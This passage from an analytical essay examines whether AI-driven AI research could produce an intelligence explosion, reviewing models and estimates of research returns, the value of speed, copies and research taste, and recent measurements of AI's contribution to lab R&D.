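If the main estimate in the first column is right, limited computing power need not prevent an explosion. The main estimate in the second column implies that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but that estimate, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

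Whitfill and Wu say that their results are qualitatively similar in every test. This is true of the second column but seems overstated for the first. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, and both 0.89 and 1.49 are within about one standard error of 1, so these two tests don't settle whether thinking can replace computing power.

The data are also weak. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power over time. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimates in the second column could be badly wrong as a result.

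Even the one-third figure is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over time would. Whitfill and Wu, who co-wrote this later paper, now call their earlier findings inconclusive. The group suggests randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams receive or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would expect from doubling each. Until someone collects better data, experimental computing power remains a serious possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves it out of its model, deferring it to future research.

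### Can speed stand in for intelligence?

Chalmers imagines a being that can carry out a Manhattan Project in a second. The real project took about three years, so a mind no better than the original physicists' would have to run about a hundred million times as fast. A competitor would have little reason to care whether speed or insight was responsible. But while thinking alone could have produced the design in a second, building the bomb would still have required the factories and the material they produced, which took most of the project's money.

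Hutter doubts that we can clearly separate speed from intelligence. Chess supports his doubt, since a program that runs faster can examine more positions and therefore plays better. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, but he also proposes to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour, and answering sooner is a difference in behaviour. We can remove the conflict by giving every system the same amount of subjective time. A faster system may score higher on an exam with a fixed finishing time, but only a better method helps if every system gets the same number of steps.

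The value of extra speed depends on what a mind can achieve with extra time. More time wouldn't help mice design a computer, but humans designed one after building on each other's discoveries for centuries, while their intelligence stayed roughly constant. Human-level AI running a thousand times as fast could do a thousand years of such thinking every year, and might use it to design a more intelligent AI.

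Under the earlier rule G′ = 1.1 × √G, intelligence has a ceiling of 1.21. If each doubling of the thinking behind a design makes the best possible result 7% more intelligent, then a million times as much thinking raises the 1.1 in the rule to about 4.2 and the ceiling to about 18. If each doubling brings only 1%, the ceiling rises to just 1.8. So speed can partly compensate for a failure of the proportionality thesis, but how far depends on how much extra thinking improves a design. Researchers who use their speed to think longer about each design also can't use it to finish sooner.

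In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share information far more fully than human scientists can. He thought one mind with the knowledge of two experts would be better than two experts in the same room. On this view, larger machines might be more intelligent as well as faster.

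Speed and intelligence differ most clearly when researchers have to wait for experiments. A faster researcher with the same skill runs out of other work sooner and then has to wait for results. A more intelligent one may need fewer experiments, or may predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu include this last ability in their model but treat it as fixed. If AI systems got better at it, they could run many more useful experiments on the same chips, which faster thinking alone could not achieve.

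## Do the returns to more researchers tell us the returns to smarter ones?

Most evidence on the returns to research comes from counting researchers. Economists estimate the crowding effect, λ, and the fishing-out effect, β, by comparing the number of people working on chips, crops or AI software with how fast the technology improved. Models of self-improving AI then apply the same estimates, treating better AI as more researchers. But the proportionality thesis is about more intelligent designers, and there is very little historical evidence about them. Chip companies employed far more engineers in 2014 than in 1971, but the engineers were probably no more intelligent.

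### More, faster or smarter

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers, each about as good as a skilled human, and λ is 0.5. If better software lets it run 2,000 of them, progress becomes 1.41 times as fast, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If the software instead makes the original 1,000 run twice as fast, each does two years' work in one. They duplicate no more than before, since the second year's work can build on the first, so progress is twice as fast, provided their experiments also take half as long.

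These two changes lead to different forecasts. The growth exponent is 1 + λ − β if gains in software efficiency are used to run more copies, and 2 − β if they are used to make each copy faster. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the exponents are 0.9 and 1.4, so the same historical estimates imply slowing progress in the first case and runaway growth in the second. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because running more copies is usually easier than making each one faster, and experiments don't speed up just because the researchers do.

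The software could also make the 1,000 researchers smarter. The Jones equation has no separate term for this, so modellers usually count a researcher who gets twice as much done as two researchers. That works if we already know how much more a smarter researcher gets done, but this is what we are trying to find out. We can learn how much another researcher of the same ability adds by doubling the headcount, but not how many such researchers would equal a smarter one, or whether any number would.

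### Copies of one researcher

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make a related assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity*. In their model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to effective compute raised to a power, γ (gamma), which is 1 by default. Doubling either the computing power or the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers. These researchers have the same λ and β as humans.

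If γ is below 1, each doubling of effective compute adds less research labour, and growth accelerates only if γ × λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, γ has to be above 0.8.

One objection to γ = 1 is that doubling a language model's thinking time, or the computing power used to train it, doesn't make its answers twice as good. A defender can reply that this is about the quality of a single answer, whereas copies of a researcher work on different tasks in parallel. This reply holds for research that divides into separate tasks, but not for finding one good idea, since asking a chatbot five times doesn't produce an idea five times as good.

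A second objection is that copies share blind spots. Suppose a research plan has a flaw that any one researcher has a 50% chance of missing. Ten researchers who judge independently will all miss it about once in a thousand times. Ten identical copies will all miss it half the time, because they look at the plan in the same way. Scientific progress has often depended on disagreement between people with different training and temperaments, and a company staffed by copies of one mind would lack such disagreement.

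The defender answers by imagining a machine that can copy Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company, and comparing 100 more engineers with 100 copies of Ava. The copies start with the same knowledge and ideas, but they can study different subjects and develop new ideas. The engineers come from a limited pool of talent, so as the company hires more, the new recruits are on average less able than those it already has.

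Less productive recruits can also make historical data understate the returns to research effort. Suppose that whenever a field doubles in size, the newcomers are half as productive as the people already there. Each doubling then raises research effort by only 50%. If progress becomes 1.41 times as fast, estimating λ from headcount gives 0.5, but the true value for researchers of constant quality is about 0.85. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows, so estimates based on human headcounts could be too low for them.

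The case for copying Ava is strong for 100 copies and weaker for a million, when the most useful differences between them may have run out. But λ already allows for some duplication, so a critic needs to show that copies of an AI duplicate each other's work more than people do. Recent tests give the critic some support:

- Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked AI models to choose what a research project should do next. Different models shared some preferences that the human authors of the research did not. Mixing several models may therefore remove fewer blind spots than we'd hope, although a shared preference isn't necessarily a mistake.
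- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' proposals with the research that human communities went on to publish. The agents often chose similar directions but seldom arrived at the same concrete approaches, and using a larger population of agents didn't change this. Where their proposals departed from human research, they tended to be weaker.
- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose experiments based on recent papers, working alone or in teams. The teams cost more without clearly producing better proposals overall.

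These tests are about coming up with ideas, where extra copies probably help least. They don't show how much more a company could achieve by running a thousand projects at once, but they suggest that larger numbers are a poor substitute for better judgement.

### An efficiency explosion as a lower bound

Models that count only the number of researchers describe an "efficiency explosion", Ord's term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* for AI labour getting cheaper but no smarter. He treats this as "something of a lower bound" on what could happen. At every stage, the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines gains in efficiency and intelligence.

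The reasoning is that a company that can build a smarter AI can always run more copies of the old one instead, so the extra option can't make its best available outcome worse. But this gives us a lower bound only if the efficiency model is right about the copies. If they duplicate each other's work more than people do, or have to wait for experiments that the model leaves out, even the efficiency explosion may not happen. The AI must also be able to do all of the research. If a company has a million AI programmers but no AI that can choose a research direction, it still has to wait for people to choose one.

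It is also a bound on what a company could achieve, which may differ from what the company chooses to do. Companies want smarter models to sell, and a smarter model often needs more compute to run. If it needs twice as much, the same chips run half as many copies, which slows research by 29% when λ is 0.5. Its greater intelligence then has to make research 41% faster to make up the loss.

Human-level AI could become a million times cheaper to run without any system becoming more intelligent, so a lower bound on efficiency isn't a lower bound on intelligence. An efficiency explosion can therefore happen even if the thesis is false, although it would provide an enormous amount of labour for trying to build something smarter.

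### Why enough first-year students aren't a leading researcher

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, introduces its model with an absurd consequence of treating research labour as a single quantity that we can add up. Some number of first-year computer science students would have to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI would have to be able to replace a strong one.

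To avoid this, Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only humans can do. The model separates progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. It holds fixed the number of human researchers and the computing power available to run AI researchers.

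The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. The table gives the total research capacity, calculated from the model's formula using Tadepalli's main value of σ, 0.61. A capacity of 1 is what the human researchers could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
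|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the top row, increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to an unlimited amount adds very little capacity, because humans still have to do half the tasks, as with the first-year students. In the first column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Capacity becomes very large only when both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do keep increasing.

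Progress then follows the Jones equation, with research capacity in place of the number of researchers. When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. An intelligence explosion then requires two ratios to be above 1:

- efficiency returns = λ × η / β
- capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β)

Efficiency returns are essentially the returns ratio, r, with efficiency measured by the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the same kind of ratio for the limit set by human-only tasks, which the last column of the table gives. In the long run, the lower of the two ratios determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, so a very high value for one can't compensate for a value below 1 for the other.

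In one respect this reverses Ord's lower bound. Someone who looks only at efficiency assumes that human-only tasks never limit progress. If they do, efficiency returns above 1 are necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Ord's bound applies to AI that can do every research task, whereas Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to humans, though their share can become arbitrarily small.

### The two conditions in practice

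Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Staff at leading AI companies have multiplied by about 2.4 a year since late 2022. Efficiency has multiplied by about 2.5 a year, averaged over four estimates. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

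The four estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The first is 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions, adjusted for better hardware. It gets half the weight in the average because it is closest to the quantity the model uses. Two estimates based on training, one for language models and one for image recognition, are about 2.7 and 2.5 times a year. The fourth counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and is just 9% a year. Efficiency returns would be 1.36 using the first estimate alone and 0.10 using the fourth alone. The price data also cover a different period from the staff data, running from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data start in late 2022.

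Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The estimate has three steps:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. About 46% of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power.
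2. Human completion times for METR's tasks suggest how work is spread between short and long tasks. On this evidence, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do.
3. Comparing the resulting rate of automation with the growth in research staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The second step relies on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. If we fit the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, instead of only those longer than four, capability returns drop to about 1.4. The value of σ comes from models of automation in the wider economy, since nobody has estimated it for AI research tasks.

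Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. The results were:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. On these estimates, adding the capability condition changes the result only modestly, since 56% of simulations would have passed on efficiency alone.

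But the model only partly solves the problem of the first-year students. Within each task, it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does a task brilliantly is equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli thinks this assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It is reasonable for fixing a bug, but choosing a research direction is also a task, and skill at it is probably a large part of the difference between Radford and a student.

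Measuring difficulty by time makes this worse. Choosing between two research directions may take an afternoon, while cleaning a dataset takes a week. An AI with a time horizon of a day would count as able to make the choice but not to clean the data. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research, because it treats AI that surpasses the best humans at a task as only more efficient.

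### Research taste

AI researchers often call this kind of judgement research taste. It includes deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that if an intelligence explosion happens, improvements in research taste will probably be the main cause, because computing power for experiments will be scarce and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

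In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can complete. A "taste-only singularity" occurs if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose further progress needs 50% more research effort after each doubling of effective compute. If each doubling also improves AI's taste by more than 50%, progress speeds up even with no additional experiments. This condition is close to the proportionality thesis, since it requires better AI to be sufficiently better at improving AI.

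Deciding how quickly taste improves is difficult. The model starts from differences between people, assuming that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. It then extends the same pattern beyond the human range. If there were no upper limit, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. This resembles a quantitative version of Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. The pattern may describe people well, but we have no evidence that it continues so far above them. The group says that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

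### Measuring taste directly

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, replaced one of those guesses with a measurement. They wrote eight AI research problems with no published solutions, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, they divided the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment and interprets the result. The Coder, which is the same model in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets one H100, a data-centre AI chip, for up to 40 hours of use.

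They also recruited 24 human experts to act as the Researcher, with the same Coder and budget. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

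These figures provide evidence that headcounts can't, because the Researcher is a single agent running one experiment at a time, so the gain can't come from having more researchers. It could partly come from more thinking, since the budget doesn't limit how much the Researcher thinks while experiments run. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for much longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for that rise ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this is only weak evidence that extra thinking can improve taste.

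Part of good taste is knowing how an experiment will turn out without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows. But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

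The closest figure to design capacity is the quality of the final result after the full 40 hours, not the compute multiplier. Relative to the experts' results, this quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. The two trends are compatible because, when results improve slowly with extra computing power, even a slightly better researcher can save a lot of it. But whether research ability is accelerating depends on the measure, and the one closer to the thesis shows steady growth.

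The benchmark results also show little sign of original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods. None of the experts' submissions met that standard either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Problems that allow only 40 hours on one chip may not reward invention. But if further progress in AI does depend on inventions, we can't use the benchmark to determine whether models with higher scores are better at making them.

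### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and, in most cases, a quick and reliable way to score solutions, but real AI research often provides neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never attempted this version, so the comparison with them is unfair to the model.

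AI has done less impressively in tests of choosing what to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, published in August 2026, measures how often AI models and human experts prefer the same one of two research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. This rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Kanke found that AI agents proposed many worthwhile experiments, but didn't show that the agents' rankings were any better than picking whichever experiment they had written down first.

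The same division appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve as quickly as the part they did. If those parts improve more slowly, the 88% is too high. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

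Cunningham and colleagues also avoid converting researcher quality into numbers of researchers, by asking directly how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation leaves out the possibility that better taste helps a company learn more from its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that including this effect would make progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI ran all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

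### Which way the inference errs

We can see how much the benefit of smarter researchers might matter by adding a quality effect, θ (theta), to the growth exponent:

p = 1 + λ − β + θ

Each doubling of A now makes AI researchers smart enough to multiply the pace of research by 2^θ, on top of the effect of having more of them. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the exponent is 0.9 without the quality effect, so progress slows in percentage terms. The exponent rises to 1 if θ is 0.1, meaning smarter researchers speed up research by only 7% per doubling. An estimate based only on the number of researchers can therefore predict a slowdown that a small improvement in their quality would prevent.

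The error can also go the other way, making it too optimistic to count AI copies as researchers. If copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, so that λ is really 0.35, the quality effect has to be 19% per doubling instead of 7%. And as long as AI can't do some research tasks, an additional copy is worth less than an additional person, who can do those tasks too.

The inference therefore probably overstates the feedback while AI still depends on people for parts of the research, and understates it once AI can do everything they can. But an underestimate of the feedback isn't evidence for the thesis, which requires the benefit of greater intelligence to keep up as AI improves. The value of θ at the human level doesn't tell us its value for a system ten times as intelligent. TasteVal has begun to measure how taste changes from one model to the next, but the best model it tested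 is only slightly better than the best human experts, and the thesis has to hold far beyond that point.

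## What do measurements of AI progress say about the feedback?

The evidence is indirect because nobody has measured and compared the design capacity of two AI systems. Most of it concerns the returns ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress can accelerate only if r is above 1.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grew by 40% a year and effort by 20%, r would be 2. This works only if efficiency has grown at a steady rate. In the Jones equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is research effort and A is efficiency, so more effort speeds progress up and higher efficiency slows it down. The rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals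 β times the growth rate of efficiency, in which case the ratio of the growth rates is λ/β, which is r.

### Two answers for one chess program

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried this on Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on the project's testing platform, and efficiency by how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of daily tests by 23%, so the simple method gives an r of 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4.

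They then fitted λ and β to the whole record, allowing for random fluctuations and for jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. This gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. This estimate implies that progress would slow down if a chess program did its own research, whereas their first estimate implied that it would speed up.

The simple method went wrong because it credits all the progress to growth in effort. If the number of tests had never grown, the developers would still have improved the program, and dividing their progress by zero growth would make r infinite. The second answer is more reliable, but its standard error of 0.15 is too large to rule out an r of 1.

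Unlike the simple method, the fuller one can test whether effort made any difference. For Stockfish, the effect of effort was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues regard this as only weak evidence, because developers may have put in more effort when progress already looked promising. For the US economy, which economists often cite as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity grew so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three years would normally be for separating λ from β.

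### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues had much less data on four other fields. For each, they had a single figure for how fast efficiency had improved, and they counted the people publishing research in the field. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and narrowed it using that one observation.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | r, simple method | r, fuller method | 90% range |
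|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (testing whether logical conditions are compatible) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their r is more than twice as high because far fewer researchers joined the field. The simple estimates imply that the number of researchers doubled about every eight years for SAT solvers and every 13 months for computer vision.

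All four central estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. The results also depend on who counts as a researcher. If a new field is defined narrowly, it starts with a handful of people, so it appears to grow very fast and r comes out low. Counting only people can make r too high, because AI researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, which may have caused some of the progress.

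A draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* used these figures as evidence that strong growth is plausible, but got some of them wrong. It started the 90% range for computer vision at 0.082 instead of 0.82, which made the evidence look weaker than it is. It also took 1.51 for linear programming from the simple method and 1.58 for reinforcement learning from the fuller one. The draft was meant to use the simple method throughout, on the grounds that it leaves less room for errors in the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the fuller method, because the simple one depends on the same model and adds problems of its own, as the chess example shows. The fuller method lowers the linear programming figure from 1.51 to 1.08, barely above the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, reduces the whole set to a single value of about 1.25.

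### Adjusting the estimate for AI researchers

These figures describe human researchers whose computing power kept growing. To assess an intelligence explosion, we need to know what happens when AI does the research on a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on the same evidence and estimated values between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, revised the estimate to a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started with the data from computer vision, which they considered the best, and made five adjustments.

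| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers with new easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

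The first adjustment matters most for the proportionality thesis because it estimates the benefit of smarter AI rather than more copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden judge that this improvement is equivalent to two doublings in the number of AI researchers, so the new model is as useful as four times as many copies of the old one. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

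If we repeat their steps with one doubling, the final r is 0.6. With 1.7 doublings it is 1.02, and with 2.5 it is 1.5. So whether their central estimate implies acceleration depends almost entirely on how much more a smarter researcher contributes, and headcounts provide hardly any evidence about that.

They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, because 58% of the range they chose for r lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. They also expect r to fall steadily to zero as software approaches the physical limit on its efficiency, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after efficiency has improved about 50-fold.

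Even so, they give a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in one year. Much of that probability comes from the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, which they expect to make software progress about eight times as fast. If software progress then stayed at that speed, with r exactly 1, one year would bring eight years of it. Software has produced about half of all AI progress, so this equals about four years of overall AI progress at the usual rate. Their forecast so depends less on the thesis than it may seem.

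More recent estimates haven't settled whether r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 1.07 and lists two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training efficiency multiplies each year by 1.5 at small scale, 2.5 at the largest scale, or 3 on average. For all of AI development, including the stages after the main training run, they cite 3.5 and 10. If research effort triples every year, the simple method converts these five figures to r values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1.

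### How much does one generation add to the next?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-unit gain in AI capability raises the capability of the next generation. This question is much closer to the thesis.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing software affects how easily researchers find the next improvement. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms. Progress can accelerate without any growth in people or chips only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

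They rearrange this condition into three numbers whose product must be above 1:

- **The return to research.** This is r again, but with effort defined to include computing power as well as people. They estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, which gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models that used different amounts of computing power suggests that each doubling adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect.
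- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research gets done when AI gains one point on the index. They found almost no direct evidence about it, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

A return of 1 means that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow down. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 4.5 points must double the amount of research. This requires about 17% more research per point, or 15% with the simpler arithmetic that Cunningham and colleagues use. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by their arithmetic, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

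They then estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had found no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

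At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency increases research by about 48%, but the threshold is 100%. Reaching it would have required the engineers to gain nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

### How firm is the 9%?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it relies on engineers judging their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, which needs chips for experiments. If staff account for a third of research spending, as one estimate suggests for model training, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point.

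These corrections make the feedback weaker, but a higher return to research would make it stronger. The table multiplies the three numbers under different assumptions. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

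Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. It uses the engineers' own estimate and the fastest estimate of software progress, and it assumes that research inputs only tripled and that doubling efficiency still adds 4.5 points. So the conclusion that progress isn't yet sustaining itself holds under most reasonable changes to these estimates and assumptions, but not all.

A more serious problem is that 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, and none during the first eight, each recent point would be worth 19%, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running AI for internal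 coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI much more useful than before, but it also means research inputs have been growing faster. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research has fallen.

The assumption that better algorithms are equivalent to more chips may also fail. Some improvements help only when developers train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available chips. In that case, if the number of chips stopped growing, AI could discover much better algorithms and gain nothing from them. This is hard to detect in past data, because the number of chips has always been growing.

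However, the calculation omits feedback through revenue. More capable AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of what they spend. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out partly because they are slower. Including them would lower the threshold, but progress would then depend on building more chips and data centres.

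### Faster algorithms without broader abilities

The core loop depends only on AI getting better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Chalmers draws a very similar distinction between G, which amplifies itself, and H, which we care about.

Suppose that the efficiency of algorithms first doubles in 12 months and then doubles again in 8. If the first doubling adds 10 points to AI's broad abilities and the second adds only 6, the broad abilities go from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 9, so their progress slows down even though progress in algorithms is speeding up.

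This could happen if broad abilities need data that better algorithms can't replace, such as data on medical treatments or business strategies whose results take years to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might not stay narrow, since an AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a much better way for machines to learn.

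Their own calculation can't show the difference, because the Epoch index combines many kinds of test. If AI is improving faster at research than on the average benchmark, gains on the index could understate the feedback.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe their own research directly, but what they publish is hard to compare. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that they divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated it.

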